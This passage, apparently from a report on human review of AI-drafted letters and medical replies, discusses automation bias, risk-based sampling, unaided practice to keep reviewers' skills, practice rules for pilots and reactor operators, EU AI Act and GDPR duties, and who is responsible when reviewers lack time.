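| | She reviews everything | The risky 300 include 16 of the errors | The risky 300 include 10 of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
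| Drafts reviewed | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Errors caught | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Errors that get through | 9 | 8 | 13 |

With a good risk score, she catches slightly more errors in less than a third of the time, because she flags more readily when errors are common. With a poor score, 13 errors get through instead of 8. These figures are calculations, not trial results, and they assume that errors in risky drafts are no harder to spot. The firm also has to keep checking a random sample of the other 700 to know whether its risk score is good or poor. The cough reply, for example, could easily get a low risk score because it is a polite answer to a routine question.

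### Practice without the draft

A way of working that makes reviewers less likely to defer to AI may not help them maintain their skills, and a trial that measures only immediate accuracy can't show whether it does. The trials differ in how far their measurements extend beyond the moment of use.

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for the AI | Immediate accuracy with AI | 30 seconds per meal in the waiting version |
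| Written reasons | Immediate decisions about AI suggestions | About 3 minutes for 8 suggestions |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Immediate review of AI drafts | Not established |
| Planning before prompting | The next task, still with AI | 11.5 minutes on the first task |
| Writing before AI text is available | Checking AI text without help, in the same session | None in total |

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) report the planning trial in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They asked 297 people to write two business briefs with AI. For the first brief, a random half had to fill in panels about the message, the reader and the steps of the analysis before the AI wrote anything. This group's briefs were slightly better, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 (0.29 standard deviations). On the second brief, with no panels, the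 group kept a smaller lead (0.21 standard deviations) and took no longer than the others.

An AI did most of the scoring, but human raters who read 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage than the AI did. The planners also remembered their topics better three days later, although only about half of the participants returned for that test. The planners rated the AI as less helpful, so a firm that relied on satisfaction scores would probably have removed the panels. Kewenig and colleagues didn't test whether the planners could write a better brief by themselves or find errors in someone else's. Reviewers who receive finished drafts also write no prompts, but they could still list what a good reply must contain before opening each draft.

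Regular work without AI is the obvious way to maintain skill, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Japanese endoscopists who had AI in half of their rooms kept up their detection rates, and pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand. The extra time is easier to calculate. If a letter takes 20 minutes to write and an AI draft takes 5 to check, writing one letter in 20 without AI raises the average time per letter from 5 minutes to 5.75, or 15%.

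Simulations can give reviewers practice on the most important cases, which may not come up in real work. A doctor could write replies for a month without seeing a case of a drug side effect, while a simulation could give her ten in an afternoon and, after each one, show her what she missed. The trial in which an AI coached people in empathic communication suggests that practice with immediate feedback can work well, but it taught a different skill.

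Hints are a compromise between a full draft and none, and they largely prevented the harm in the Turkish school trial. In a clinic, the software might first show a hint such as "check medications started in the last two months" and offer its draft only after the doctor has written a sentence or two. A doctor in a hurry will find this annoying, so it makes more sense during training.

Juniors have the most to gain from writing first. Kewenig and colleagues describe a study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI. These students did no better at the time but gained the most on a later task without AI. A manager who judged the method only by its immediate results would have seen no reason to keep it.

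But people can sometimes learn more with less effort. In another study that Kewenig and colleagues describe, people who saw good AI-written examples of cover letters put in less effort during practice, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. A junior could benefit from both effort and examples by writing her own reply, comparing it with the AI's, and discussing the differences with a senior colleague. She should still see some faulty drafts, because otherwise she may learn to assume the AI's version is correct.

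### Dividing 400 hours among ten people

Suppose ten people at an insurance company, two of them juniors, work 40 hours a week each. They check 4,800 AI-drafted letters a week, of which 2% (96) are faulty. Each check takes 5 minutes, so checking every letter takes all 400 of the team's weekly hours. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The company sorts the letters by risk. The riskier half contains 80% of the errors. For these letters, reviewers read the customer's file and note what the reply should say before they open the draft, which adds two minutes. They check only a random tenth of the other letters.

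| Activity | Calculation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| **Review** | | **300** |
| Risky letters, with a view noted first | 2,400 × 7 minutes | 280 |
| Random sample of other letters | 240 × 5 minutes | 20 |
| **Unaided practice** | | **60** |
| Replies to past cases, written without AI | 120 × 20 minutes | 40 |
| Feedback on those replies | 120 × 10 minutes | 20 |
| **Testing** | | **40** |
| Planted errors in the risky queue | 60 × 7 minutes | 7 |
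| Second check of approved letters | 240 × 5 minutes | 20 |
| Unaided quarterly tests, 80 minutes each | Ten people, spread over 13 weeks | 1 |
| Writing and scoring test cases | Allowance | 12 |

The practice hours needn't be equal. The two juniors could have 15 hours each and the eight seniors just under 4 each. The juniors would then write about 30 replies a week and review fewer letters.

At a hit rate of 60%, checking everything catches about 58 of the 96 faulty letters. If noting a view first raises the hit rate to 70%, the new plan catches about 55, so at the start it misses about three more a week. It catches more than the old system only if the old system's hit rate would fall below about 57%. If noting a view first doesn't raise the hit rate, the new plan catches about 47, and the old system's hit rate would have to fall below 49%.

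The accuracy of the sorting matters even more. If the risky half contains only half of the errors, the plan catches about 36 errors and the company should abandon it. Two months of results from the random sample should be enough to show whether the sorting works, because reviewers should find about one error a week in the sample if it does and about three if it doesn't.

Practice takes time that reviewers could spend checking letters. In 60 hours, the team could check another 720 low-risk letters and catch three or four more errors a week. If the hit rate on risky letters fell by about 4.5 percentage points, the team would miss that many more errors, so the practice is worthwhile if it prevents a larger fall.

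## Practice rules for checkers and legal limits on monitoring staff

In a busy week, the insurance company could easily cancel its 60 hours of unaided practice to clear a backlog of letters. US nuclear plants and airlines have less freedom to cancel practice because regulators set a practice floor, the minimum amount of recent work people must do to stay qualified.

### How reactor operators and pilots stay qualified

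*Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a nuclear power plant operator to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 to 60 hours) each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts.

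Time on shift gives a reactor operator little practice with faults if nothing goes wrong. So operators must also rehearse specific events, unless the regulator has approved a different training programme. Every year they practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, and responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. Every two years they practise responding to a malfunction in an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for anything they can't do at the plant. They must also pass an operating test every year.

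Airline pilots have a much smaller minimum. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. A pilot who hasn't must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, who evaluates other pilots. One of the takeoffs must include a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot.

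This rule doesn't require a pilot to fly by hand. Even if she does, three takeoffs and landings give her little practice at the thinking tasks that the pilots in Casner's study found hardest, such as keeping track of their position without a map.

Neither regulation specifies how much skill its minimum should preserve. Gan and Gan would set the minimum based on the share of errors that people must be able to catch unaided until help arrives.

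A clinic adapting the nuclear rule would have to count the replies a doctor writes without a draft instead of her hours at work, because she could meet an hours requirement by approving drafts all day. It could require 20 such replies a quarter and a yearly unaided test that includes rare cases. A doctor who fell short would review alongside a colleague until she caught up. The figure of 20 is a guess, and the clinic should adjust it once it has test results.

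### Advice without measurement

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first promoted flying by hand through advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low and to emphasise manual flying in training, but airlines were free to ignore it.

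Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that only two of nine randomly selected airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged flying by hand under normal conditions. One of those restricted it to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure.

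The FAA replied that its 2013 training rule already required more manual flying, including on arrivals and departures. Airlines didn't have to comply until 2019, according to the auditors, so the audit can't show whether the rule worked. The auditors had also asked for measures of how well pilots monitor the automation, which is the part of their job most like reviewing AI drafts. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but did not agree to base training on such measures.

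A firm that only encourages its staff to do some work without AI could end up in the same position unless it keeps the practice records described earlier.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Software that drafts routine letters may well fall outside this category. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

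*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and weakened the duty on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly.

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Now |
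| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design them so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organisations that deploy high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities are not exempt, but they have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

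Article 4 used to require firms to ensure that their staff were AI literate. Firms now only have to support the development of AI literacy, and they needn't guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of firm and was a burden on small ones. A short course on how language models make mistakes might therefore satisfy Article 4, but it wouldn't teach a doctor medical facts, such as that lisinopril can cause a cough.

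Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to understand what the system can and can't do and to remain aware of automation bias, according to wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They worry that providers will only display a notice about it, and argue that the article should instead require measures that reduce it. A permanent warning on every draft is unlikely to achieve much, for the reasons given earlier. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk that providers will encourage reviewers to reject too much, which would be costly for the firm and could harm the people affected by its decisions.

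*Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, does not require practice or repeat tests. Firms must assign reviewers who have the necessary competence, so a firm arguably breaks the rule as soon as its reviewers lose it. But without a test, neither the firm nor the regulator would know. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could explain how firms should keep their reviewers competent.

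### Testing reviewers lawfully

Edit logs and test scores are personal data if the firm can link them to a named reviewer. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies to them, and the AI Act doesn't change that. An employer needs a legal ground for collecting the data. Consent is rarely a good one, because an employee can't easily refuse her boss. The employer must also tell staff what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs for that purpose. If 80 minutes of test cases a quarter would show whether a doctor's skill is declining, the clinic will find it hard to justify recording her screen all year.

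Under the GDPR, an employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This is a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have serious effects on people, so a firm shouldn't let its software automatically suspend a reviewer whose score drops below a limit.

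EU countries can add stricter rules for employment. In Germany, for example, a works council elected by the staff has a say in whether the employer introduces technology that monitors their behaviour or performance, so a firm may need the council's agreement before it switches on edit logs. Under the British Information Commissioner's Office's 2023 guidance, covert monitoring of workers is justified only in exceptional circumstances, which is another reason to tell reviewers about planted errors in advance.

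The AI Act adds duties if the firm uses AI to evaluate its reviewers. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or help decide on promotion or dismissal. These duties don't apply when a manager counts how many planted errors each doctor found, because that doesn't involve AI, but they probably would if a language model rated the quality of each doctor's edits.

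From December 2027, an employer will have to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system. It will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee the system. The duty to inform workers doesn't include consulting them, but national law may also require consultation or agreement.

### Training or discipline

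Nuclear regulators treat weak test results mainly as a reason for training. Exams must show where operators need retraining, and the training programme must offer an accelerated course to anyone whose evaluation clearly shows a need for it. If an operator fails, the regulator may require extra training before she returns to licensed duties. Failing is still serious, because operators can't renew their licences without passing.

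High stakes can change what a test measures. A pilot who evaluates others on the FAA's behalf told the 2016 auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the chance of a mistake that would count against them. The examiner then learns how well they fly with the autopilot, not without it. This is one person's impression, and the auditors didn't measure how often it happens, but a reviewer who is nervous about losing her job could similarly use AI in secret during an unaided test.

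A reviewer can also raise her catch rate without cheating or getting better at spotting errors. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 catches 60% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If her manager threatens to discipline anyone who catches less than 80%, she can reach that target by flagging drafts on weaker suspicion. Her false-alarm rate would rise to about 14.5%, so she would flag about 142 of 980 sound drafts instead of 49.

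Test results also depend on chance. Suppose a clinic formally warns any doctor who finds fewer than half of 30 planted errors. A doctor who finds 60% of errors on average would still have about a 10% chance of getting a warning. Among ten such doctors, there is a 64% chance that at least one would get a warning. Waiting for two bad results in a row would cut that 64% to about 9%, but the clinic would take longer to identify someone who really needed help.

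The clinic has to decide before it starts testing whether the results will be used for training or discipline, partly because the GDPR restricts employers from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. If the clinic promises its doctors that the results are only for training and then uses them to dismiss someone, it may break the law, and its doctors will have good reason to distrust the next test.

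An employer could use two separate tests. In the first, it would frequently plant errors in drafts and use the results to guide training, but not to decide pay or promotion. The second, a longer unaided test that doctors could retake, would determine whether they may approve replies alone. Doctors would still be tempted to cheat on the second test, so someone should supervise it. A doctor who failed could keep working while she retrained, with a colleague checking her replies. This would protect patients without treating a lost skill as misconduct. Discipline makes more sense for deliberate acts, such as sharing the test answers or using a script to approve drafts unread.

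### When the reviewer had no time to check

Health guidance tends to place responsibility on the person who signs. Bala, an analyst at a medical billing company, quotes 2025 guidance on AI scribes from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care. The Commission warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias and states that responsibility for the accuracy of the scribe's notes "remains with the clinician." Bala adds that a practice should check whether it schedules enough time for review or assumes that the AI got everything right.

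An example shows how much the schedule can matter. Suppose a doctor receives 60 drafts a day and needs three minutes to check each one, but the clinic gives her only one hour a day instead of the three she needs. She checks 20 properly and approves the other 40 unread. Suppose also that 2% of the 6,000 drafts she receives over 100 working days are faulty, and that she catches 60% of the errors in the drafts she checks.

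| | Faulty drafts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours a day | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| One hour a day | 120 | 24 | 96 |

The schedule caused half of the 96 missed errors. The clinic should be held responsible for those, even if the doctor's name is on every reply. She would have missed the other 48 even with enough time, so a single miss doesn't show that she was careless.

The AI Act doesn't clearly settle who is responsible for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider must make reviewers aware of the bias, while the organisation that deploys the system controls their workload. They want future technical standards to hold both accountable. They also warn that automation bias will be hard to prove, partly because in many cases nobody knows the right answer.

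Article 26 requires firms to give overseers authority and support. Authority could reasonably include the power to stop the queue, and support could reasonably include enough time. However, the article doesn't mention time, and it leaves firms free to organise their own resources.

The doctor still has a duty to speak up when she can't do the job properly. If she had three hours and spent two on something else, she should be held responsible for the drafts she didn't read. But if she told her manager in March that she could check only 20 drafts an hour, and he didn't change the schedule, he can't fairly blame her for an unread draft in June.
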